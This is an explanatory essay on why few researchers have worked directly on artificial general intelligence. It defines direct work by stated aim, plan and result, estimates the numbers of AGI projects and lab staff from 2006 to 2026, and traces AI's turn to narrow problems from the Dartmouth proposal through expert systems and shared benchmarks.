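# Why so few researchers have worked directly on artificial general intelligence

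## What does it mean to work on general intelligence directly?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. Its founders wanted to build a thinking machine, and four of them stated that goal in the 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name. For most of the decades since, few AI researchers have tried to build one. Most have instead written programs for specific tasks, such as playing chess, proving theorems or diagnosing a disease. Marvin Minsky, one of the four, complained in an interview in David Stork's book *HAL's Legacy* that "only a small community" had concentrated on general intelligence. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin open their preface to *Artificial general intelligence* (2007) with the remark.

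The usual explanations for why so few researchers have worked directly on general intelligence are that there was no agreed theory of how to build one, and that such work was slow to show results and bad for a career. But how few there were depends on what counts as working on general intelligence. For instance, it is not obvious whether to include someone who teaches a program to play a board game at a company whose stated purpose is to build a thinking machine.

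### Narrow AI and AGI

A narrow AI is a system built for one task or domain, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. The standard example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) write in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that Deep Blue might also have beaten Kasparov at multiplication, but at little else.

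Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across a wide range of domains, often with human ability as the yardstick, but more specific definitions vary. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of their book, Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that solves complex problems in many domains and runs itself, with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". OpenAI's 2018 charter doesn't mention feelings and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is one of several definitions in *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

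The computer scientist Pei Wang separates four meanings of "general" in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction last updated in February 2026. Critics sometimes take the word to mean "can solve all problems", which Wang says no AGI researcher has ever proposed. Those who see large language models (systems that learn to predict text and then to carry out tasks) as the right path usually mean all the problems that humans can solve. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal agent, covers all computable problems, though AIXI itself cannot be computed. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, can try any problem it can represent, but it may not succeed. Someone working toward one of these kinds of generality may reasonably think that people working toward another are working on something else.

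How general a system is also differs from how well it performs. Pocket calculators outperform humans, but only at arithmetic. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), and it had little to do with the AI field. Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, was worried about arms races. He used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation. His examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle.

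The people who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI". That was too provocative, since narrow AI is real too, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) instead credits the term jointly to Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss, who also contributed to the book. Goertzel and Pennachin decided against the existing phrase "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the makers of a strong chess program.

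Some people still found the new term insulting. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, called it "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). Bryson thought it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on frivolous aims, even though some of those aims, such as playing games, later helped the field advance. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was more charitable, telling the magazine that frustrated researchers were trying to get back to the original goal.

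In a 2023 interview that ran in AIPressRoom's *Google DeepMind wants to define what counts as artificial general intelligence*, Legg recalled having no especially clear definition in mind and thinking of AGI "more as a field of study, rather than an artifact". Wang and Goertzel similarly define it as research and development that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability. Under this definition, a count of AGI researchers can include people who spend their whole careers in the field without building a general machine. Defining AGI as an artifact would make building one the final test.

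### Three tests of direct work

The simplest test is **stated aim**, which counts work on AGI as direct if the people doing it say that AGI is their goal. Goertzel and Pennachin used this test when they set AGI work apart as "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". It is easy to apply, because it only requires reading what people write about their own work, but it misses researchers who hide their aim and includes projects that claim the aim without pursuing it. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the first AGI workshop, in 2006, brought to light many researchers with private AGI ambitions, and even private projects, who kept quiet because of the risk to their reputations. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that declared a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it, and listed them separately.

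Voss and Jovanović propose a stricter test, under which work counts only if it is a clearly identified step in an overall, detailed plan to achieve AGI. They say that very little AI research meets this standard and that research on generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) does not. They call the measure objective, but somebody still has to decide which plans are serious. Voss and Jovanović have designed their own cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memory, reasoning, learning and control mechanisms for a whole mind, and they regard such architectures as the most direct path to AGI. A researcher who favored another path would get different answers from the same test.

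One can also ignore intentions and judge the work by its **result**, which is whether the system it produced is general. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, grade systems by what they can do, not how they do it, on separate scales for performance and generality. By their grading, ChatGPT already counted as "emerging" AGI in 2023. They did not specify which tasks to use, or how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, so the grading is partly a matter of judgment. For a historian, the test also has the drawback that nobody could pass it until somebody built a general system, no matter how hard they had tried.

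### Five hard cases

The three tests often disagree.

| Work | Stated aim | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes for the company, doubtful for the program | Disputed | Narrow |
| Soar | Yes, though some say it lapsed | Yes, if an architecture is plan enough | Not general |
| An image classifier | No | No | Narrow |
| A paper on scaling laws | Often unstated | Depends on one's view of scaling | No system of its own |
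| A safety researcher at a frontier lab | To make AGI safe, not to build it | Yes, if the plan includes safety | Shares in the lab's systems |

AlphaGo is DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to develop AGI, according to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME, and the survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues accordingly counts the company as an AGI project. Wang leaves AlphaGo off a list of representative AGI projects, on the ground that it is not clearly oriented to AGI. These judgments are compatible because the survey classifies organisations and Wang classifies systems. It is harder to tell whether DeepMind planned its work on Go as a step towards AGI. Voss and Jovanović describe DeepMind as only "nominally" working on AGI, and they complain that companies set out to beat humans at games to secure more funding. Bryson's point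 about games is some evidence that the work was part of a plan, although work can turn out to be helpful without having been planned that way. However well AlphaGo plays, it is a narrow program because it plays only Go.

Soar, a cognitive architecture that began as Allen Newell's attempt at a unified theory of cognition, does best on the plan test. Wang cites Newell for the strategy of designing the architecture first and then fitting the modules to it, which is about as close to an overall plan as AI research has come. A strict judge could still fail Soar, because Voss and Jovanović fault existing architectures for lacking a deep theory of learning and cognition. Nobody suggests that Soar is itself a general intelligence, but sources disagree about whether it still aims to be one. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that Soar had once aimed for human-level AGI and had since "retreated" to experiments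 in limited areas of cognitive science. They were building a rival system, Novamente, which is a reason to discount their opinion slightly. Fitzgerald and colleagues still listed Soar as an active AGI project in 2020.

An image classifier, which might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia", fails all three tests. Much narrow work assumes that solving small problems in isolation adds up to solving the large one. Pennachin and Goertzel accept this only in part, because the best way to build one piece of a mind by itself may be very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. But Voss and Jovanović themselves recount that around 2012 researchers worked out how to train neural networks with massive amounts of data and computing power. That brought breakthroughs in image recognition, speech and translation, and eventually the text generators that some people now call general.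 So work on recognising pictures contributed to those systems, even though it wasn't direct work on general intelligence by any of the tests.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the amount of calculation used to train it. A paper on scaling laws need not mention AGI. METR notes that some people expect a few more years of scaling to produce AGI, while others think that fundamentally new approaches are necessary. For the first group, a formula that predicts how much a larger model will improve is an identified step in a plan to build AGI. Voss and Jovanović belong to the second group and don't count such research as work on AGI. The two groups can disagree about this even if they accept everything in the paper. The formula itself is not a system, though laboratories may use it to build one.

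The last case is a safety researcher at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general models. This researcher aims to make AGI behave as its makers intend, which is different from aiming to build it. Fitzgerald and colleagues list independent safety projects in an appendix, alongside hardware projects, as technical work related to AGI but not directed at building it. However, they do count DeepMind, which has its own safety team, so the same research can be included or excluded depending on who funds it. Legg is hard to classify because he co-founded DeepMind to build AGI and then led its AGI safety team. Under the plan test, the safety researcher has a good claim to be working on AGI directly, because a plan for a general system that people would be willing to run presumably needs some alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as intended. Legg told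 TIME that DeepMind was using a range of them on its Gemini model.

### When "few" is true

In 2023 Voss and Jovanović wrote that only a "tiny number" of the tens of thousands of AI researchers were working directly on AGI. The same year, TIME reported that Legg's internal AGI community at DeepMind had around 600 members, about a quarter of the staff. AGI was DeepMind's founding mission, so judged by the company's stated aim, all of its roughly 2,400 staff were working on AGI. If we count only members of Legg's group, as a rough sign of personal interest, the number is 600. On the plan test, as Voss and Jovanović apply it, the number may be close to zero. Judged by results, if Morris and colleagues graded correctly, the teams behind ChatGPT had already built an early AGI, whatever they thought they were doing. The claim that few researchers were working on AGI in 2023 is therefore true on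 the plan test but false if we judge by aim or result.

Unless otherwise noted, direct work on AGI means research whose stated aim is to build a general system. Counts of projects and people use this definition because surveys can collect stated aims. Claims about career choices and reputation use it too, though a bad reputation gives researchers a reason to keep their aims private. The argument about a missing theory is instead about plans, and the 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived is about results.

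Using the plan test for more than this would create a problem. If work is direct only when it carries out a step in a detailed plan for AGI, and nobody has a credible plan, then nobody does direct work. The first of the two usual explanations would then be true by definition, but it wouldn't explain why researchers chose the problems they did. Stated aim leaves the question open, because people can set out to build a general intelligence, and say so publicly, without knowing how.

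## How many people have worked on it, and how many do now?

Nobody has taken a census of the people working on AGI. The available figures come from attendance at a few early conferences, two surveys of AGI projects, and staff numbers for the companies that now employ most of the people involved. These figures aren't directly comparable, because conference attendance includes anyone who came and company staff numbers include non-researchers such as accountants. They suggest roughly a few dozen people in 2006, between several hundred and a few thousand in 2020, and more than ten thousand in 2026 if we count everyone at the largest labs.

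### The AGI conferences

About 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006, according to Wang. They disagreed about what AGI was and how to achieve it, but they agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole. Some people with the same aim must have been absent, including those who had not heard of the workshop and those who preferred to keep such ambitions quiet.

Mainstream AI researchers did not share the group's outlook, so its members started their own conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009. They and the researchers who have since joined them are usually called the AGI community. The organisers of the first conference, AGI-08, held at the University of Memphis, accepted 49 papers. More than 130 people attended the conference and more than 60 attended the accompanying workshop, though the two audiences probably overlapped. Attendance had tripled in two years,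 but conferences also attract students and curious outsiders, and many attendees may not have been building anything.

The organisers of AGI-09 then capped attendance at 150, so the attendance figure could not have shown a doubling of interest even if one had occurred within a year.

Public attendance figures for later years are hard to find, so the size of the proceedings has to serve as a substitute. dblp's *18th AGI 2025*, an entry in an online computer science bibliography, lists at least two volumes of papers from the 2025 conference in Reykjavik. For 2026, the AGI Society scheduled four days in San Francisco, with speakers from Google DeepMind, MIT and Tufts University among others, according to Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026). The conference has probably grown, but these sources don't show by how much.

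NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, now draws well over 10,000 people a year. If the AGI conference had stayed near its 2009 attendance cap, it would be about 1% of that size. This comparison understates direct work on AGI, because some people at NeurIPS work for companies that aim to build it, and many people have pursued AGI without joining the community around the AGI conference.

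### Two surveys of AGI projects

For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to find every active AGI project in the world and found 45. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wanted to know who might build AGI and whether they were being careful. Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72.

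They started from the 2017 list, older technical surveys, and recent papers from the AGI conference and journal. They also searched the web, Google Scholar and LinkedIn, and added three sources that Baum had not used: Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, where programmers publish code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active in 2020 if it had made any visible update since 2018, such as a paper or a blog post, even if the update showed no progress. A project that disbanded in 2019 still counted.

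The team used whatever information was public to code each project by institution, country, goals, engagement with safety, size and a few other attributes. They admit that another team might have coded the same material differently, and they borrow Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set".

Better searching accounts for almost all of the 60% increase from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020. Of the 39 projects that were new to the survey, 24 had already been active in 2017. Adding these to the original 45, along with one more that had come and gone in the meantime, gives a corrected figure of 70 for 2017. The team found 26 of the new projects through Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions, so with Baum's original methods it would have found 46 projects in 2020, one more than in 2017.

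However, comparing 70 projects with 72 slightly understates the growth. Six of the 70 had no public presence in 2017 and were discovered only later. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that about six more projects may have been hidden in 2020, which would bring that year's total to 78. The field may therefore have gained eight projects in three years rather than two. This is still very little growth for a period when interest in AI as a whole was rising fast.

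Thirteen of the 70 projects active in 2017 had stopped by 2020, while 15 others had started. Some academic projects stopped when their leaders retired or changed jobs, and Microsoft dissolved the Montreal company Maluuba after buying it.

Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that both totals are lower bounds because they used only public information. They also searched mainly in English, which could matter a lot for China and Russia.

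### Who the projects were

Private companies were at least partly responsible for 39 of the 72 projects in 2020, up from 32 in the corrected figures for 2017. Universities had 15, down from 21. Nonprofits and publicly traded companies had six each, government institutions had three, and seven projects had no institution behind them at all. (Four projects had two kinds of home, so these numbers add up to 76.)

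The United States led 32 projects, China five and the United Kingdom four. Teams in 37 countries took part, but nobody in Germany or Israel led a project, though both countries are important technology centres. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that nine projects had military connections, mostly funding for basic research, and found no sign that any government was pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

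Teams on 38 projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, and teams on 26 said they wanted to advance knowledge or build AGI for its intellectual interest. Some gave both reasons, and 18 gave no classifiable reason. Only three said they wanted to make a profit, although 45 projects belonged to for-profit companies. Public statements are probably a better guide to what people are trying to build than to why they are building it.

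Eighteen projects were working on the risks of AGI, 12 acknowledged the risks without working on them, and four dismissed them. The team found no position on safety for the other 38. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a cluster of academic projects that pursued knowledge and neglected safety, and a cluster of companies that wanted to benefit humanity and took safety seriously. Academic and corporate projects clearly differed in their goals, but they differed less on safety than this suggests. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 at least acknowledged the risks, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones.

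Some projects on the list qualify only under a loose standard. Two of them are Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, large Swiss-based efforts to simulate the brain, which the team included because it counts a working brain simulation as a type of AGI. The Human Brain Project's stated goals were to understand cognition, study diseases and reduce experiments on animals, so on a strict reading of the stated-aim test it doesn't belong on the list.

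The list is strict in other places. It leaves out 39 projects that declared a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. Some may have declared it only to appear in search results. The team also looked carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies, including several of the industry's richest, and found none as of 2020. The seven were Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter.

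### From projects to people

Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the projects into five bands by staff size but did not publish a total for staff. Multiplying the number of projects in each band by the band's minimum and maximum staff size gives the following rough range for 2020.

| Size band (full-time staff) | Projects | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (about 5 or fewer) | 30 | 30 × 1 = 30 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
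| Small-medium (5 to 15) | 23 | 23 × 5 = 115 | 23 × 15 = 345 |
| Medium (15 to 30) | 13 | 13 × 15 = 195 | 13 × 30 = 390 |
| Medium-large (30 to 50) | 2 | 2 × 30 = 60 | 2 × 50 = 100 |
| Large (50 or more) | 4 | 4 × 50 = 200 | No upper limit |
| Total | 72 | 600 | 985, plus the large projects |

The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Their size category, more than 100 full-time staff, has no upper limit, so the high estimate requires a guess. If the four averaged 500 people each, they would add 2,000, for a total of 2,985. A reasonable range for 2020 is therefore 600 to 3,000 people.

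Most of the uncertainty comes from the four largest projects. The other 68 had between 400 and 985 staff in total, so probably fewer than a thousand people worldwide were working full-time on a publicly visible AGI project outside those four. Voss and Jovanović put the number of AI researchers in 2023 in the tens of thousands. If there were 50,000, the 2020 range would be between 1% and 6% of that number.

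These numbers are rough. The team also considered part-time staff, outside collaborators, publications and funding when assigning each project a band, so a project's band might not match its payroll. Some of the smallest projects were one person's hobby and took less time than a full-time job. Even at a small company, not all staff are researchers.

The same arithmetic for 2017, using the corrected list, gives between 418 and 1,005 people at the 66 projects below the top band. That range is almost the same as in 2020, so the smaller projects hardly grew in staff either. Growth in the top band wouldn't show up, because a company that went from 60 people to 1,000 would stay in it. The four largest projects of 2020 were also the four largest of 2017.

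### The deep-learning researchers left out

The most important decision in the 2020 survey was how to treat deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless building AGI was a stated goal. There was far too much deep learning work to examine project by project, and including all of it would have obscured everything else and yielded only "the unremarkable finding that there is a lot of active deep learning work".

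They treated deep learning as possibly relevant to AGI, noting that it already showed some generality and that experts disagreed about whether it could be extended into AGI or was fundamentally limited. The exclusion is correct for a count by stated aim.

Still, the total depends heavily on whether deep-learning researchers are counted. Including all of them would raise the 2020 total from at most a few thousand to perhaps tens of thousands, and it would no longer be true that only a small share of AI researchers worked on general intelligence. Such a count would be hard to defend, because most of those researchers were working on specific applications. But large language models came out of deep learning, and excluding all of these researchers would leave out some who made those models possible without being in a project that mentioned AGI.

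The number of AGI researchers can depend heavily on which groups count as AGI projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, because they decided that it had done some AGI work with DeepMind but focused on narrow AI. Google has since merged it with DeepMind, according to *AI companies*, Epoch AI's database on firms that develop general models. The merger made Google Brain's researchers part of an AGI project, though some of them may have kept doing the same work.

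### Staff at the frontier labs

In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind together had almost 3,500 employees, more than the highest estimate for all 72 projects surveyed three years earlier. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February to 770 later in the year, and Anthropic from 85 to 300. DeepMind had about 2,400 staff that year, according to TIME.

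By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff, though Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* still placed them well behind Google DeepMind. In 2026 Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* gave OpenAI's staff as roughly 4,500. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, which would have meant hiring about 12 people a day. The 4,500 figure is safer to use than the target, but it will probably be out of date by December.

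Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* reported roughly 5,000 staff at Anthropic in June 2026. Mentat is a curated news site, so an audited company filing would be better evidence. If the number is about right, Anthropic grew nearly sixtyfold in three and a half years.

None of these counts is precise. *AI companies* relies on company statements and press reports, and Epoch AI has filled gaps in the recent data by assuming that staff kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. Market-research firms often give higher numbers than the press does. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* compares the two kinds of source but doesn't find the reason for the difference. It mentions that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has cautioned against the higher numbers for OpenAI.

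Google DeepMind's headcount is also hard to compare with the others. OpenAI's includes its own support staff, while many of Google's support staff work outside the AI division and so aren't counted. Some people at Google who work on AI may also be outside the division.

### How many of them are researchers?

Many of the new employees work in sales. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classifies the jobs the labs were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research made up only 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI had 21 openings for designing its own chips, or 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all and about 50 in research.

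Denain and Hutcheson warn that counting open roles is not the same as counting staff. A company may hire ten people through one advertisement for a research engineer, or nobody. But no better public breakdown seems to exist, and the postings can at least give a range.

If existing staff are divided in the same way as the advertised jobs, OpenAI has about 315 researchers (7% of 4,500) and Anthropic about 600 (12% of 5,000). These estimates are probably too low, because sales hiring has sped up recently and earlier hires are likely to include a larger share of researchers.

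If everyone outside sales were a researcher, OpenAI would have about 3,240 researchers and Anthropic about 3,450. These figures are certainly too high, because they include lawyers and the people who plan data centres. The two companies together therefore have between 900 and 6,700 researchers. Narrowing this range would require a breakdown of their actual staff.

Job titles would not show who works directly on artificial general intelligence. Anthropic, for example, was hiring people to build the simulated environments in which its models practise new skills. Work like this directly helps make a general model more capable, whether the company calls the people doing it researchers or engineers.

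A headcount may also be a poorer measure of the amount of research than it used to be, because a lab can now expand its research considerably without hiring anyone. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

### Estimates under each test

For 2026, the stated-aim test gives about 12,000 people if each company's aim counts as the aim of everyone who works there: 4,500 at OpenAI, 5,000 at Anthropic and 2,400 at DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is from 2023 and is probably much too low by now. The small projects outside the labs would hardly change the total. If they still have only several hundred people, their share of all AGI staff has fallen from about a third or more in 2020 to well under a tenth.

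Counting projects has become almost meaningless as a result. In the latest version of his list of representative AGI projects, Wang uses ChatGPT to represent all large language models, so they take up one entry, just as AERA, a cognitive architecture from Reykjavik, does.

On the plan test, the number for 2026 could be most of the labs' technical staff if scaling counts as a plan, or almost nobody if it doesn't. The result test adds staff at companies that build general models but say little about AGI. If Musser is right that the first large language models were already general, it also adds the teams that built them.

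| Test of direct work | 2006 to 2008 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim, all staff | About 40 at the first workshop; over 130 at the first conference | 600 to 3,000 | About 12,000 or more at three labs |
| Stated aim, researchers only | Most of the 40 | Some part of the 600 to 3,000 | 900 to 6,700 at OpenAI and Anthropic, plus those at Google DeepMind |
| Plan | A few dozen at most | From almost none up to the stated-aim figure | Almost none for Voss and Jovanović; several thousand if scaling is a plan |
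| Result | None | None, or the small teams behind the first large language models | Several thousand at the three labs, plus the makers of general models elsewhere |

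## Why did a field founded to build general intelligence turn to narrow problems?

The few dozen researchers at the first AGI workshop in 2006 were returning to an aim that the founders of AI had stated fifty years earlier. By then, most of the field had moved to narrow problems. The general programs of the 1950s and 1960s worked only on puzzles and simplified worlds, and governments grew less willing to pay for open-ended research. But researchers who worked on separate parts of the problem got results they could measure.

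### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to spend two months together in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought the computers of the day might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they saw the main obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

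The founders hoped for "a significant advance" on one or more problems by the end of the summer, not the thinking machine they are sometimes said to have promised. Their list of problems included language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement, abstraction and creativity. So they had already divided intelligence into parts, and they didn't explain how the parts would work together. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), points out that they didn't describe human intelligence either.

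Limited equipment also led early researchers to work on small problems. According to Brooks, the world had only a handful of digital computers in 1955, with at most a few tens of kilobytes of memory. In the early 1960s, anyone who wanted to work on computer vision had to print a photograph, attach it to a drum and rotate the drum past a single light sensor. Games, logic and typed arithmetic problems needed no sensors, so people worked on those first. Alan Turing had reasoned similarly in 1948, when he suggested starting with games and cryptography.

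### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), the best-known early attempt at a program that was not tied to one subject. They kept the method for solving problems separate from the description of any particular problem. The method, means-ends analysis, works as follows:

1. Compare the current situation with the goal and pick the most important difference.
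2. Look up an action that reduces this kind of difference.
3. If the action is possible, take it and return to step 1. If it isn't, make whatever is missing a new goal and apply the same method to that.

One of the tasks for GPS was a puzzle about a monkey that wants bananas hanging out of reach. Climbing on a box would reduce the difference in height between the monkey and the bananas. The box is in the wrong place, so moving it under the bananas becomes a new goal. The monkey has to be next to the box to push it, so walking to the box becomes another goal. The monkey can do that straight away, and the program can then work back up through its goals to the bananas.

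George Ernst and Newell eventually got GPS to handle eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and some symbolic integration. For each one, a person had to write down the possible situations, the actions, the differences that mattered and which actions reduced them. In the monkey puzzle, somebody had already decided that only the positions of the monkey, the box and the bananas were relevant. Writing such a description is easy for a puzzle, but nobody knew how to do it for medicine or for running a household. Much of the intelligence was in these descriptions, which GPS could not produce itself.

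Longer problems also caused trouble, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans. Means-ends analysis helps by ignoring actions that don't reduce the current difference between the state and the goal, but only if somebody has chosen well which differences to consider. It can also mislead, because some problems require a step away from the goal, such as rowing the boat back in the puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river.

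Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute used the same idea in a robot called Shakey, which they worked on from 1966 to 1972. The US military's research agency, now called DARPA, funded the work. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) describes Shakey as the first robot that could perceive and reason about its surroundings. It could work out, for example, that it had to roll up a ramp before it could push a box off a platform. But it operated only in a few rooms with boxes, doors, ramps and light switches, and a typical plan had six steps.

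### Failed predictions and lost funding

Some of the founders had expected much faster progress. Simon and Newell forecast in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years later. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1967 Minsky expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation. Turing had estimated that sixty programmers could do the job in fifty years, or 3,000 person-years of work. Brooks thought that people had put in at least a million person-years by 2018.

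Brooks also writes that researchers of the time did not think human-level intelligence was near. That may be true of most of them, but Simon and Minsky, who were among the most prominent, had predicted dates for it, and funders could hold the field to those dates.

The first large funding cut came in machine translation. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most American funding for it soon ended. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI as a whole. His 1973 report sorted the work by purpose. Some researchers wanted to automate particular tasks, such as recognising printed characters, and others wanted to model the brain. Lighthill thought both aims reasonable, though the results had been disappointing.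 The rest of the field hoped to connect the two, mainly by building general-purpose robots, and Lighthill saw little worth continuing in that work. A central reason was that the number of possible sequences grew explosively with the size of the problem, so programs that had done well on small problems failed on larger ones.

The council then cut its support for AI, which survived at only a few British universities. Someone who took Lighthill's advice could still automate a task or study the brain, but had little reason to build a general robot. John McCarthy, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, objected that Lighthill had left out AI's main subject, the study of problem-solving in its own right, whether in people or machines.

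In 1969, the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA kept asking for military uses. It stopped funding the robot Shakey in 1972 because, according to Brachman, Gunning and Burke, it was still interested in the reasoning problems but not in the hardware. It also cancelled an assistant for maintenance technicians that was meant to combine vision, planning and language. These cuts were part of the first "AI winter", when funding for AI and belief in it fell sharply.

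The field had begun to divide before its funding was cut. In 1963, Larry Roberts wrote a thesis on recovering the edges of wooden blocks from photographs. Other researchers then treated seeing the blocks as solved in principle and worked on planning or language in simulated worlds of blocks. In *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again* (2006), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman attributes AI's fragmentation mainly to growth. He argues that problems turned out to have deep sub-problems, and that people found it hard enough to keep up with their own area.

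Brachman, Gunning and Burke likewise think that specialists naturally stay with their specialities, and usually build something together only when an outside sponsor with a lot of money makes them. All three had managed AI programmes at DARPA, so they had some reason to stress the importance of sponsors. Still, their view fits the dates, since the field had begun dividing into specialities before the cuts removed the main support for projects that might have worked against the division.

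### Expert systems

The next wave of funding went to expert systems, which were deliberately limited in scope. These programs apply rules collected from human specialists, such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, then suspect this bacterium". Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, argued that a program's power comes much more from the knowledge it contains about a subject than from its general method of reasoning. This was close to the opposite of the idea behind GPS.

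For a while the evidence favoured Feigenbaum. MYCIN, a Stanford program with several hundred rules, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated its advice on meningitis at least as highly as that of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to check that customers' orders contained all the necessary parts, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Researchers who wanted to show that AI was useful now had a method that worked on sufficiently narrow subjects.

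Expert systems failed abruptly on cases their rules didn't cover, and people had to keep the rules up to date. XCON grew to thousands of rules. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many AI programs collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become as good at a lower price. Many AI companies closed, and a second AI winter followed.

DARPA had meanwhile tried to combine several expert systems in the Pilot's Associate, an assistant for fighter pilots. A team at Lockheed built five, for jobs such as assessing the situation and planning tactics, and designed in detail how they would communicate. According to Brachman, Gunning and Burke, when the team ran them together, each followed its own strategy and the pilot got conflicting advice. The team had to add a shared representation of plans and goals so that all five worked towards the same ends. DARPA never delivered the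 assistant to pilots, partly because nobody had a general way for it to reason about geometry, such as where an aircraft would be at the end of a manoeuvre.

DARPA's self-driving vehicle of the same period did somewhat better, driving cross-country at up to 5 km/h and completing about 75% of its test runs. DARPA still cancelled it in 1988 and for more than a decade mostly funded individual technologies.

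### Subfields with shared data

From the late 1980s, researchers in several of these specialities began to measure progress in a new way. In speech recognition, DARPA and the US standards institute gave every team the same recordings to train on and then scored their programs on recordings that none of them had heard. The usual score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

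Here *S* is the number of words the program got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words spoken. A program that gets five words wrong, misses three and adds two in a 100-word passage has an error rate of 10%.

This let researchers compare programs from different laboratories without agreeing on a theory of language. A student could lower the error rate by half a percentage point and publish the result, and a sponsor could check from year to year whether its money was making a difference. Similar tests followed in the 1990s for searching documents, parsing sentences and reading handwritten digits. The tests also made statistical methods more popular than hand-written rules, because statistical programs usually scored better.

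Nobody had a comparable test for a partly built general intelligence. A team building such a system could enter a speech competition, but it would probably lose to a team that worked only on speech, and its score would measure little of the rest of its system.

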